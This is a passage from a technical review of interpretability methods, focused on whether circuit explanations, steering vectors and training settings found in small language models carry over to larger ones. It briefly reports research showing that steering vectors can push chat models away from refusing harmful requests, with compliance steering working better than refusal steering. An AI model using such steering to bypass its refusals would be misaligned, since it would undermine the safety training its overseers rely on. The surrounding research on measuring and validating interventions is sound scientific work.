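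The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Rai and colleagues included a similar copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred both ways. They also count any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, which is a strict standard. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might well have counted that as a one-way failure, whereas Makou and colleagues attribute it to the rare-word circuits being larger. So incomplete circuits may explain some of the 86 pairs that transferred only one way, and the seven that failed both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms.

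The amount of overlap doesn't show which reading is right. Those seven pairs had a median overlap of 0.45 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit), higher than the 0.385 that Makou and colleagues found between repeated runs on the same word set in their largest model. The discovery methods differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Testing what the unshared parts of the circuits do gives better evidence. If those parts help only on their own prompts, and ablating them harms only those prompts, the model has more than one mechanism. If they help everywhere, the circuits are probably different samples of the same mechanism.

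These tests should keep only the selected connections. Most circuit studies instead keep every output of the selected components. In Makou and colleagues' experiment, doing so raised the accuracy of the shared connections by up to 85 percentage points.

### The right result for the wrong reason

An explanation can hold across new seeds and prompts and still be wrong about why the intervention works. In long calculations, language models often write one wrong sign and do everything after it correctly. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied this error on matrix determinants and integration by parts in five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. They identified the layers that contributed most to the sign and subtracted a direction from the residual stream there. In Llama 3.3 70B, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integrals not used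 to find the direction. Random directions of the same length flipped 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across the experiment.

The direction represents "minus", whether or not minus is right. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same subtraction to correct determinants in Llama, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. Anyone who had tested it only on wrong minus signs could naturally have concluded that the direction represents the error, and would have expected the subtraction to help a larger model too. If most of that model's minus signs were already correct, the subtraction could do more harm than good. The random directions had ruled out general disruption as the cause, but only tests on correct answers could show that the researchers had mislabeled the direction.

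Multiple-choice tests can lead to a similar mistake, because a vector may steer the model towards a label such as "A" rather than the answer it stands for. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average standardised effect of steering was 4.94 with the original answer encoding and about zero when the encoding was reversed. The effect would have stayed the same if the vector acted only on meaning and changed sign if it acted only on labels, so an average near zero suggests that both contributed and cancelled out.

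Sometimes a steering vector's direction hardly matters. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays with 20 random vectors of the same strength. In the CheXOne model, all three kinds of steering vector changed the score by an amount within or near the random range, so an explanation based on what those vectors represent has little support even in that model.

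### Locating a behaviour and changing it

Many explanations locate a behaviour in a particular part of the model, and many interventions target that part on the assumption that it is the best place to change the behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested that assumption in 2023 on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that the model could reproduce.

The localization method was causal tracing. The researcher first runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", to which the model answers "Seattle" with probability 0.92. Adding noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, but restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers (five in the main experiments). The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

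tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

For the edits, the study mainly used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. It scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Edits did not work better at layers with larger tracing effects, though they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

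That comparison has a weakness. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poor result. But the conclusion holds without that comparison. Across four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to work on the noisy prompt itself, the goal most like tracing. The study's interpretation is that tracing finds where a fact's information passes through the model, but an edit at another layer can override that information.

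In later work, Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) edited facts in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training only the components that each localization method selected. Methods that trace effects on the output often did no better than training the whole model. Edits to the MLP layers that look up the fact held up better when the questions became multiple-choice and when someone tried to retrain the old facts into the model. For athletes, these were the layers where a classifier's accuracy at reading the person's sport from the activations rose rapidly. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that output tracing favours components that turn stored information into an answer, so editing them leaves the information itself in place. Localization may therefore be more useful when it identifies an intermediate variable than when it only measures effects on the output.

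Other results agree with the 2023 finding. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that ablation identified layers 13 to 15 of one model as the main source of the repeated token, while the best edit acted at layers 10 and 12. Ablation can show which layers settle the output token, but preventing a loop may require editing earlier ones.

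The same gap appears in steering. In every model and task that Agarwal and colleagues tested, at least 70% of the sign errors peaked in the last quarter of the layers, yet the share of wrong minus signs they could flip ranged from 4% to 93%. Phi-4's errors were among the most concentrated (97% and 100% peaked in that last quarter), but it was the hardest model to steer, apparently because about 15 layers contribute to the sign. Phi-4 was also the smallest of the five models, so moving the intervention from Llama to Phi-4 would be a failed transfer from a larger model to a smaller one.

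Jing and colleagues found that a vector's effect at strength 0.1 was much more useful for predicting its effect at 0.25 and 0.5 than localization features were. Those features, such as how well the activations separated two answers, added little to the forecasts. Given one success and one failure, predictors that included the response at 0.1 ranked the success higher about 80% to 83% of the time. Nobody seems to have an equally easy test for weight edits. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, two rules for predicting when localized editing would work both failed, and in one model the outcome changed with the random seed.

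So the success or failure of an edit at a located site doesn't show whether the location was right. Wang and Veitch found that edits at random heads often worked as well as edits at located ones.

### What an explanation must state to be testable

The claim "this direction controls refusal" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that adding the vector at layer 12, at a relative strength of 0.1, moves the activations one standard deviation along a "harmful request" direction and raises refusals of borderline requests by at least 30 percentage points. Harmless requests would be unaffected, and control vectors of the same length would change refusals by less than 3 points. This version specifies the mediator, the effect size, the inputs covered and a control intervention that should have almost no effect.

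The researcher has to be able to measure the mediator separately from the behaviour. Otherwise, a change in refusals is the only evidence that the vector acted on perceived harm. The inputs should include cases where the explanation predicts no change or even damage. The correct minus signs were such cases for Agarwal and colleagues.

It is best to write down the predicted size of the effect before running the test. Agarwal and colleagues set numerical pass marks before scoring their held-out data, and 23 of 29 predictions passed. They included a prediction that steering would fail in Phi, which shows that a failure can support an explanation that predicted where it would occur.

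A random vector can have effects, so choosing an intervention that should do nothing takes some care. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers the kinds of events a model writes into stories. In its tests, one random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The intended directions had much larger effects, but a vector with a weaker effect would have been hard to distinguish from that control.

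*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three stricter controls: vectors of the same length as the steering vectors, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors do. The steering vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while all three controls stayed near zero. Shuffling the labels is especially useful because it keeps the examples and the procedure but removes the meaning that the explanation depends on. The equivalent control for ablations is to remove randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If removing random heads has a large effect, or one in an unexpected direction, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends at least five random draws, since a single draw can be misleading.

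## Strength and layer of an intervention on activations

An intervention can work in every retrained small model and fail in the large one because the researcher applied it too weakly, too strongly or at the wrong layer. This happens easily with activation steering, since the usual way of stating strength means something different in every model. Checking for this cause takes relatively little compute because it requires only more runs of the large model, not training.

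### Why a raw coefficient does not carry over

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the residual stream h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Many papers report only the raw coefficient α, but its effect also depends on the lengths of v and h. A vector made by subtracting average activations can vary widely in length, depending on the model and the prompts. The length of h also differs between models, and it grows with depth. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, measured it in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and describe the growth as exponential, so a coefficient that works in an early layer may be far too small in a late one. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the ratio ‖v‖/‖h‖ ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and neither rose nor fell steadily with size. Relative to the length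 of h, a coefficient of 1 therefore produced a change more than twice as large in one of these models as in another.

Relative strength, written c, takes both lengths into account:

c = α‖v‖/‖h‖, so that h′ = h + c‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Suppose the small model's stream has length 50 and its steering vector has length 5. A coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 10, so c = 0.2. In the large model the stream has length 200 and the vector length 8, and the same coefficient gives c = 16/200 = 0.08. Matching the small model would take a coefficient of 5.

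The ratio c matters because the attention and MLP parts of each layer usually rescale the stream to a standard length before they use it, so they respond to its direction. Adding a vector at right angles to h turns the stream by arctan(c), which is less than 5 degrees at c = 0.08, 11 degrees at c = 0.2, and 45 degrees at c = 1.

Researchers compute c in two slightly different ways. Some multiply by the length of the stream at each token, which turns every token by about the same angle. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses the average length over ordinary text, so tokens with short vectors turn further. Either method is fine as long as the same one is used for both models.

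Equal values of c still don't guarantee equal doses. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from three families. They used relative strengths for Gemma 3 12B that were a tenth of those for the Llama and Qwen models, because Gemma's residual stream has a much larger norm. A smaller relative strength may be enough for Gemma because much of that norm comes from a part of the stream that is the same for every input and carries little information. A push that is small compared with the whole stream could then be large compared with the part that varies.

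Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at a fixed side effect, measured on neutral sentences:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_steered)

Here p₀ and p_steered are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Matching K across two models means disturbing their predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. But K is computed from the model's output, so if the large model compensates for the added vector, matching K will raise the steering strength and hide some of that compensation. Reporting c and K together is therefore safer for diagnosis.

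### The shape of the dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the behaviour against the strength of the intervention. For steering, the curve typically starts with little visible effect, rises to a peak, and falls as the text breaks down. Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a short everyday story while steering it with a "Paris" vector. At strength c = 0.2, the model wrote fluent prose in which the character looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, it wrote little except "Parisian" and "Paris France" over and over. Increasing the strength by less than a factor of two had made the output useless. The usable range differs between concepts as well as models.

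Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of this shape with a simplified language model. It gives each context a vector, multiplies that by a matrix to score the possible next tokens, and has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. The steering vector is the usual difference of averages. Under these assumptions, steering reweights each token z exponentially:

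p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(α·M(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Differentiating gives

d log p_α(z) / dα = M(z) − M̄_α

where M̄_α is the average of M over the tokens the steered model would produce. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M, so M̄_α rises. A typical token becomes more likely until M̄_α overtakes its own M, and then becomes less likely. Only the tokens with the very highest M keep gaining, which is why an oversteered model repeats a few words. Tokens outside the target concept reach their peaks before tokens inside it, so there is a range of strengths where the concept dominates and the model still has many words to choose from.

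As α increases, the total probability of the target concept's tokens rises along an S-shaped curve and never falls. The loss on ordinary text grows as α² times half the variance of M, averaged over contexts, so a very weak push barely raises the loss, but stronger pushes raise it quickly. A real transformer rescales the stream before computing its output, so a strong enough vector outweighs the prompt's contribution. The output then depends only on v, and the loss levels off.

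Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. The loss had the predicted shape in every model. They also had another language model judge how often the concept appeared in the text. This frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where the most likely token became punctuation.

The formula contains α and M only as a product, so if M is a third as large in one model and all else is equal, that model's curve has the same shape and height but stretches over three times the range of α. Whether the curve has a peak depends on what the researcher measures, because a concept can become more and more present in the text even as the text becomes much less useful. The start of the rise may also be invisible in sampled text, since a word whose probability goes from one in a million to one in a thousand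 will still hardly ever appear. A large model's token probabilities may therefore be responding to the intervention even when its generated text looks unchanged.

In the simplified model, the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities changes linearly with α. Wu and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity, the log-probability of words for the target concept minus that of words for a control concept, but it rose and then fell. The fall probably comes from the layers after the intervention, which the simplified model leaves out.

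Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength α by first finding the largest value before the output degenerates, then searching below that limit for the value that brings out the concept most strongly while keeping the increase in loss within a set budget. Both steps must be repeated for each model.

### Does steering weaken with size?

Two studies of Llama models seem to disagree about this. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, worked with the chat versions of Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. For each layer they averaged the difference in activations between the two answers, then added or subtracted the resulting vector at that layer alone. The largest change in the model's answers,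 over all layers, shrank with size. They summarise the decline as

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y the peak effect. Put in the three sizes and the formula gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08. Almost all of the decline is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a curve with three adjustable constants can hardly help fitting three points. Ali and colleagues suggest that the larger models do more computation after the intervention, which drowns it out.

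Larger models may drown out the vector, but this experiment can't show that, because Ali and colleagues swept every layer but report no sweep over strengths. If the vector was shorter relative to the residual stream in the larger models, the same decline would appear without any drowning out. They list increasing the vector's length among the experiments to try next. They also found that steering towards compliance worked better than steering towards refusal, and suspect that safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum.

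In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters with raw coefficients from −10 to 10. They used multiple-choice questions about personality, politics, honesty, power-seeking and similar traits. In the 8-billion model, positive steering increased the intended answers up to a coefficient of about 2 and reduced them beyond that. In the 70-billion model, the range extended to about 6. The peaks were equally high, and Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally stretched copy of the smaller model's.

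Suppose both curves are parabolas, the small model's peaking at a coefficient of 1 and the large model's at 3. A researcher who reuses the small model's best coefficient in the large one will get only 5/9 of the peak effect. Steering would seem to have lost almost half its power, even though the large model can respond just as strongly. This may have happened in Llama 2, but the Llama 3 result doesn't prove it, because the models, the questions and the behaviour all differ.

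It is less clear why the curve stretched. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the damage that steering does, and the 70-billion model's text did stay coherent at higher coefficients. But steering hurt the larger model more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At a coefficient of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the score rose by 3.7% in the 8-billion model and fell by 8.4% in the 70-billion one. With vectors built from a single example, the scores fell by 31% and 60% respectively. Without the lengths of the vectors and the residual streams, we can't tell how much of the stretch comes from resistance and how much from a longer residual stream.

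### An audit of 17 models

Wu and colleagues tested whether steering depends on model size, using 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They chose 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or Einstein and Shakespeare. For each concept, they averaged the activations over a few sentences about it and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. They then used the difference to steer the model on neutral prompts such as "My favourite…is".

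The first, simple procedure added the raw vector at one fixed layer with a raw coefficient and measured the effect by the probability of the concept's first token. Across the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect increased with each step up in model size. A researcher could easily have reported from this that steerability emerges with scale.

In the next, stricter version, a concept passed only if its vector favoured its own words over its partner's, the partner's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. Wu and colleagues also switched to relative strength, but still used one hand-picked setting for all the models, two-thirds of the way through the layers at c = 1. The share of concepts that passed was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest, so steering now seemed to get worse with size.

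Finally, they chose the layer and strength separately for each model. They tried three depths and five strengths on some of the concepts, then scored the best combination on held-out concepts, rotating through four such splits. The pass rates became 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The effect was clearly positive in all five models. Its slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73), so the trend was not significant, though a moderate rise remains possible.

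| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, one fixed setting | Pass rate, held-out selection | Effect, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.50 | 0.71 | +9.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.88 | 1.00 | +17.2 |
| 4 billion | 0.25 | 0.79 | +6.9 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.79 | +13.2 |
| 14 billion | 0.25 | 0.75 | +13.1 |

(The effect is the change in log-probability of the concept's words minus that of the partner's words.)

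That interval is too narrow for a claim about size. Wu and colleagues obtained it by resampling the concepts, which treats the five models as fixed. But the effect falls from 17.2 to 6.9 between two neighbouring models, a much bigger change than any trend across the series. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope, but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. If other series of models vary this much from one size to the next, five models are too few to rule out a steep rise or decline. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test has too little power and that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, which may differ in more than size.

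They also tried to work out which choice had produced the original rise. They kept the stricter measure throughout and combined raw or relative strength with a fixed or held-out setting. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. They conclude that the rise needed all three flaws together (raw units, the first-token measure and a fixed setting) and that correcting any one of them removes it. The evidence for this is limited because all four combinations used the stricter measure, so the correction to the measure was the only one tested on its own. With raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was still +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which only just includes zero. These data therefore don't show that raw units alone caused the apparent emergence.

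The steering effect remained significant in all five models above 14 billion parameters, including the 70-billion Llama 3.1 (+4.5) and the 72-billion Qwen2.5 (+7.1). These numbers are lower than those of most smaller models, but Wu and colleagues searched only two depths and three strengths in these five models, none below c = 0.5. Since the fluent Paris story needed c = 0.2, that search could have missed the best settings. They also ran these models at reduced numerical precision, which made little difference in the one model they tested with and without the reduction. The audit therefore shows that steering still works in large models, but not whether it works as well as in smaller ones.

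### Choosing the layer

Layer numbers also need a common scale, because larger models usually have more layers. The standard scale is relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Ali and colleagues found the strongest effect at a relative depth of about 0.4 in the Llama 2 models. In Llama 3, Hao and colleagues found the strongest effect at layer 15 of 32 and layer 29 of 80, which are relative depths of 0.47 and 0.36. Using the 32-layer model's relative depth in the 80-layer model would have put the intervention eight or nine layers too late.

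Other factors affect the best layer more than model size does, though. *How Far Can You Steer?* searched for the best layer in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. The best layer was at a relative depth of 0.35 to 0.52 in two Llama models and Mistral, and 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5. In Wu and colleagues' models it was at about 0.8, the deepest of the three options they searched, so the true optimum may be deeper still. The behaviour probably explains some of this difference. A vector that only has to make the word "Paris" more likely can be added close to the output, while a vector for refusal has to be added early enough for later layers to act on it.

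The layer and the strength have to be chosen together, because a layer sweep at a single strength finds the best layer only for that strength. Another layer might do better at a higher or lower strength. Hao and colleagues swept the layers at coefficients of +1 and −1 in both models. If the 70-billion-parameter model's curve really is stretched threefold, they compared its layers at only a third of the equivalent strength. Wu and colleagues' fixed setting produced erratic pass rates. They attribute these mainly to the layer, which was too shallow for every model, and partly to the best strength differing between models.

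A search over layers and strengths needs separate data for the final test. With three layers and five strengths there are 15 combinations. If none of them has any effect and their errors are independent, the best one will still appear to have an effect of about 1.7 standard errors on average. The search also needs to be equally thorough in the small and large models, or the comparison will favour the one searched more.

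An intervention's side effects can be much harder to predict from the data used to select it than its intended effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* fixed 109 settings and then tested them on new questions. The average change in the probability of the intended answer was 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the new data. But of the settings chosen to lower scores on each of three general benchmarks by no more than 1 percentage point, only 37.5% met that limit on new questions and still had a clear effect on the behaviour. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. A setting that seems harmless in the small model may therefore fail in the large one because its side effects in the small model were underestimated.

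The study chose each layer by its effect on behaviour alone, then adjusted the strength to limit the damage. That can miss a layer with a slightly weaker effect and much less damage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed layer per model and tuned the strength for each concept by cross-validation. This is reasonable for comparing steering methods within a model, but if a method failed in another model, it would be unclear whether the choice of layer was the cause.

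The site also includes the token position. Adding a vector at every prompt token, only at the last one, or throughout the answer gives different total doses for the same c, so changing the position between models changes the intervention.

### Directions mapped from a small model

So far the large model had its own vector, derived from its own activations. When a researcher carries over the small model's vector instead, one more thing can go wrong, namely the map between the two residual streams. The usual map is affine, a matrix plus a constant offset. The researcher runs the same text through both models and fits

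h_large ≈ A·h_small + b

A steering vector v is a difference between two states, so the map's offset cancels and the mapped vector is A·v. The length of A·v depends on the quality of the fit as much as on v, so it makes sense to rescale A·v to length 1 and choose a new strength.

Besides their refusal test, Bello and colleagues compared mapped and native vectors in Gemma 2 on multiple-choice questions, over a range of strengths. On most tasks, the two kinds of vector shifted the model's preference between answers by similar amounts on individual questions. This is better evidence than a match at one strength, since two vectors can have the same effect at one strength and quite different effects at others. Bello and colleagues also note that a study from the same time reported mixed or negative results for affine maps.

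Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, transferred a direction much further, from Qwen3 1.7B to models of 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters (the largest uses 22 billion per token). The direction shortens the model's reasoning by making it less likely to stop and check its work with phrases such as "Wait". Vitenko kept the relative depth at about 0.71, added the vector at paragraph breaks, and tuned c for each model on separate questions. On 400 mathematics problems, the vector cut output length by 30% in the 1.7-billion model and by 32%, 30% and 35% in the larger ones. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer, so the maps alone don't explain the shortening.

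These percentages agree partly because Vitenko chose, among the strengths that kept accuracy within limits, the one whose saving on the tuning questions came closest to the small model's. The agreement shows that each large model has a strength at which the mapped direction does roughly what it did in the small one, but it doesn't show that the direction is equally powerful in all of them. The chosen values of c were 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, in order of model size, so relative strength needed tuning even within one family and did not change steadily with size. At c = 2, the largest model reached the length limit on 39% of its attempts at a set of competition problems, so its usable range ended not far above the chosen value.

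The layer mattered less in this case. In a small sweep on the 8-billion-parameter model, the intervention gave similar results at the layers tested from 22 to 30 of 36, and was too weak only at layer 18. When such a wide range of layers works about equally well, it is enough to intervene at the same relative depth as in the small model.

Vitenko had no native version of this direction in the larger models, because deriving one would have meant training new models to describe and reconstruct the larger models' activations. A second direction, the average state before ordinary paragraphs minus the average before "Wait", allows a comparison. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the native version shortened the output by 26.7%, and the version mapped from the 1.7-billion-parameter model shortened it by 22.0%. The map kept about four-fifths of the effect.

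Sadeghi and Becker found larger losses between families. They mapped vectors for truthfulness and sentiment among Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared each with the target model's own vector at the same side effect K. The mapped vectors kept between 44% and 93% of the own vector's effect. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which were fitted on neutral text and predicted activations much less well on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. These models differ in family more than in size, but the results give an idea of how much of the effect a fitted map can lose. If a mapped vector has half the effect of the large model's own vector, that is no evidence that the large model uses a different mechanism.

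### When the mapped direction fails

If the mapped direction fails and the native one works, the fault is probably in the map, and the failure gives little reason to doubt the small-model explanation. It may help to refit the map on text that shows the behaviour and to check how well it predicts the large model's activations on that text. The researcher should also search over strengths separately for the mapped direction before abandoning it.

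Vitenko's mapped direction shortened the output more than the native "Wait" direction did in both models where the two could be compared. Because the two directions came from different procedures, this suggests that a native vector can be mediocre, and that its failure doesn't necessarily mean the large model lacks the mechanism.

If both fail, the map can't be the only problem. None of these three mapping studies has such a case, so the choice of what to do next rests more on reasoning than on experience. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) offers a useful test, though it works within one model at a time. It takes two prompts of equal length that call for different tools and records the difference δ between the model's states at the last token. It then changes one prompt's state by adding all of δ, only the part along the steering direction, only the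 rest, or a random vector of the same length as the part along the steering direction. The part along the steering direction restored some of the difference in the model's preference between the tools. The rest of δ also had a substantial effect, while the random vectors changed the original preference by at most 8.8%.

When a large model doesn't respond to steering, the same test can show whether the problem is the direction or the site. If adding all of δ changes the behaviour but adding only the part along the steering vector doesn't, the layer is suitable and the vector fails to capture the part of δ that matters. If adding all of δ has no effect, the behaviour isn't determined at that layer and token, and the researcher should look elsewhere in the network.

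A vector can detect a concept almost perfectly and still be relatively weak at changing a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker compared the average-difference vector for truthfulness with the direction that best distinguished true answers from false ones. When side effects were equal, the direction that best distinguished the answers moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the average-difference vector did. A researcher who used an average difference in the small model and a classifier's direction in the large one could mistake the weaker result for an effect of model size.

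### Telling strength, site and other causes apart

One can separate these causes by plotting the whole curve in both models at several relative depths, doubling the strength at each step. On a logarithmic strength axis, a curve stretched over three times the range looks like the same curve shifted sideways.

A sideways shift with a peak of the same height, as in Llama 3, suggests that the intervention was applied at the wrong strength. If the shift disappears when the researcher plots the results against c instead of α, the lengths of the vector and the stream fully explain it. If some of the shift remains, the large model needs a different relative strength, as the Qwen3 models did in Vitenko's experiment. Neither result weakens the small model's explanation.

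If the curve is low at the layer copied from the small model but reaches its full height at another layer, the intervention probably failed because it was applied at the wrong layer. The researcher should compare the curves on held-out questions, since noise alone can easily shift the best layer in a sweep by one or two.

If the curve is flat at every layer, neither the strength nor the site of the intervention explains the failure. This conclusion requires a sweep that increases the strength until the text breaks down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that a strong enough vector eventually takes over the output, so if the text never breaks down, either the vector was too weak or, quite possibly, a bug kept it from reaching the model. The curve is truly flat only if the model goes from normal text to nonsense without showing the intended behaviour in between.

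*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives one reason why this can happen. It approximates a vector's effect on the output as what the model's final layer would produce from the vector alone. A nonlinear classifier can easily find a concept in the activations even when the difference of averages doesn't line up with the words that express it. Steering along that difference then has no effect. The researcher can check for this by passing the vector through the final layer and seeing which words it favours. This check is most informative for late layers and for behaviours expressed in particular words, since a vector added at an early layer can also act through the layers after it.

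Often the large model's curve will not be flat, but its best peak will be lower than the small model's. Possible causes include a lossy map, a poor native vector, less room to improve, and partial compensation, such as a model's tendency to recover from steering as it generates more text. To narrow down the cause, the researcher can measure the mediator a few layers after the intervention and plot the behaviour against that measurement rather than c. If the two models' curves coincide, the large model still uses the mediator in the same way, but the intervention moves it less. If the mediator moves as far as it did in the small model and the behaviour still changes less, raising the strength is unlikely to show why.

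## Learning rate, weight decay and other training settings

Copying a training setting from a small model to a large one can go wrong in the same way as copying a steering coefficient. Suppose a researcher finds that a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay suppresses some behaviour in a small model, then uses the same value in a model eight times as wide. That value will change the outputs of the large model's layers by a different amount at every step, so it is in effect a different intervention. If it fails, the researcher hasn't tested whether the explanation holds in the large model.

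### Why the learning rate depends on width

The learning rate η controls how far the weights move at each training step. Adam, the optimizer that AdamW extends, divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical recent size. The size largely cancels, so each weight moves up or down by about η. One output of a layer with n inputs is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and one training step changes it by

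Δy = Δw₁x₁ + Δw₂x₂ + … + Δwₙxₙ

The gradient for each weight is its input times the gradient for y, so for a single training example, all the products Δwⱼxⱼ have the same sign. They add up to about nη times the average size of an input, so η has to fall as 1/n to keep the change in the output the same at every width. If the signs of the weight changes were unrelated to the inputs, most of the products would cancel and Δy would grow only as η√n.

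If the best learning rate for layers with 1,024 inputs is 0.004, layers with 4,096 inputs need 0.001. Copying 0.004 to the larger layers would change their outputs four times as much per step as intended. A learning rate copied from a small model is more likely to be too high for a large one, whereas the steering coefficient copied from the small Llama 3 model was too weak for the large one.

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, applies this reasoning to the whole network. Greg Yang and Edward Hu, who introduced it in 2021, required each layer's activations, and their changes at each step, to stay the same size as the network gets wider. From this they worked out how the initial weights and learning rate of each kind of layer should depend on n. Researchers can then tune the learning rate on a narrow model and convert it for a wide one.

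Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compared muP with a standard version that divides every learning rate by n. Both versions treat the hidden layers alike, but they differ in four other respects:

| | Standard version | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embedding layer | falls as 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate of the normalization layers | falls as 1/n | constant |
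| Initial variance of the last layer's weights | falls as 1/n | falls as 1/n² |
| Scaling of attention scores, for heads of size d | 1/√d | 1/d |

The embedding layer looks up a vector for each token instead of summing over n inputs, so the argument for a lower learning rate doesn't apply to it. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the differences between muP and the standard version at widths from 128 to 2,048, and found that the embedding layer accounted for most of muP's advantage. The standard version trained unstably near its best learning rate, which made its losses much harder to predict across widths. Keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant removed the instability, and lowering that rate in muP brought it back. Someone who divided every learning rate by n could easily have mistaken this instability for a property of wide models. The experiments used one random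 seed per setting and went up to about 1 billion parameters.

Yang and Hu derived muP for networks that grow ever wider while the dataset and number of training steps stay fixed, and assumed that updates align fully with activations. Ordinary language model training violates all three conditions. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths appeared only in 2026, and it covers only linear networks. So muP gives researchers a good first guess for the large model's learning rate, but they still have to test it.

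### Alignment fades, and weight decay takes over

In October 2025, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested the alignment assumption while training LLaMA-style models. They wrote the relative change in a layer's output as

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = A · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

where W is the layer's weight matrix, Y its output, and A the alignment ratio, which compares how well the inputs line up with the update and with the weights themselves. At the start of training the weights are random and A is roughly √n, as muP assumes. In the experiments, A soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow layers need the same relative update, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, and muP makes it too small in the wide ones.

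The single-example derivation leaves out the rest of the batch. Each batch in these experiments had about a million tokens, and each token contributes a weight update in its own direction. The model's width was only a few thousand, so for any one token, the combined updates from the others can outweigh its own, although they align with its activations mostly by chance. This matters less early in training, when the tokens' gradients are more alike.

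Weight decay determines what happens later. In the common version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Let N be the number of weights in a matrix. If successive updates are uncorrelated, each step adds about η²N to ‖W‖², while decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when

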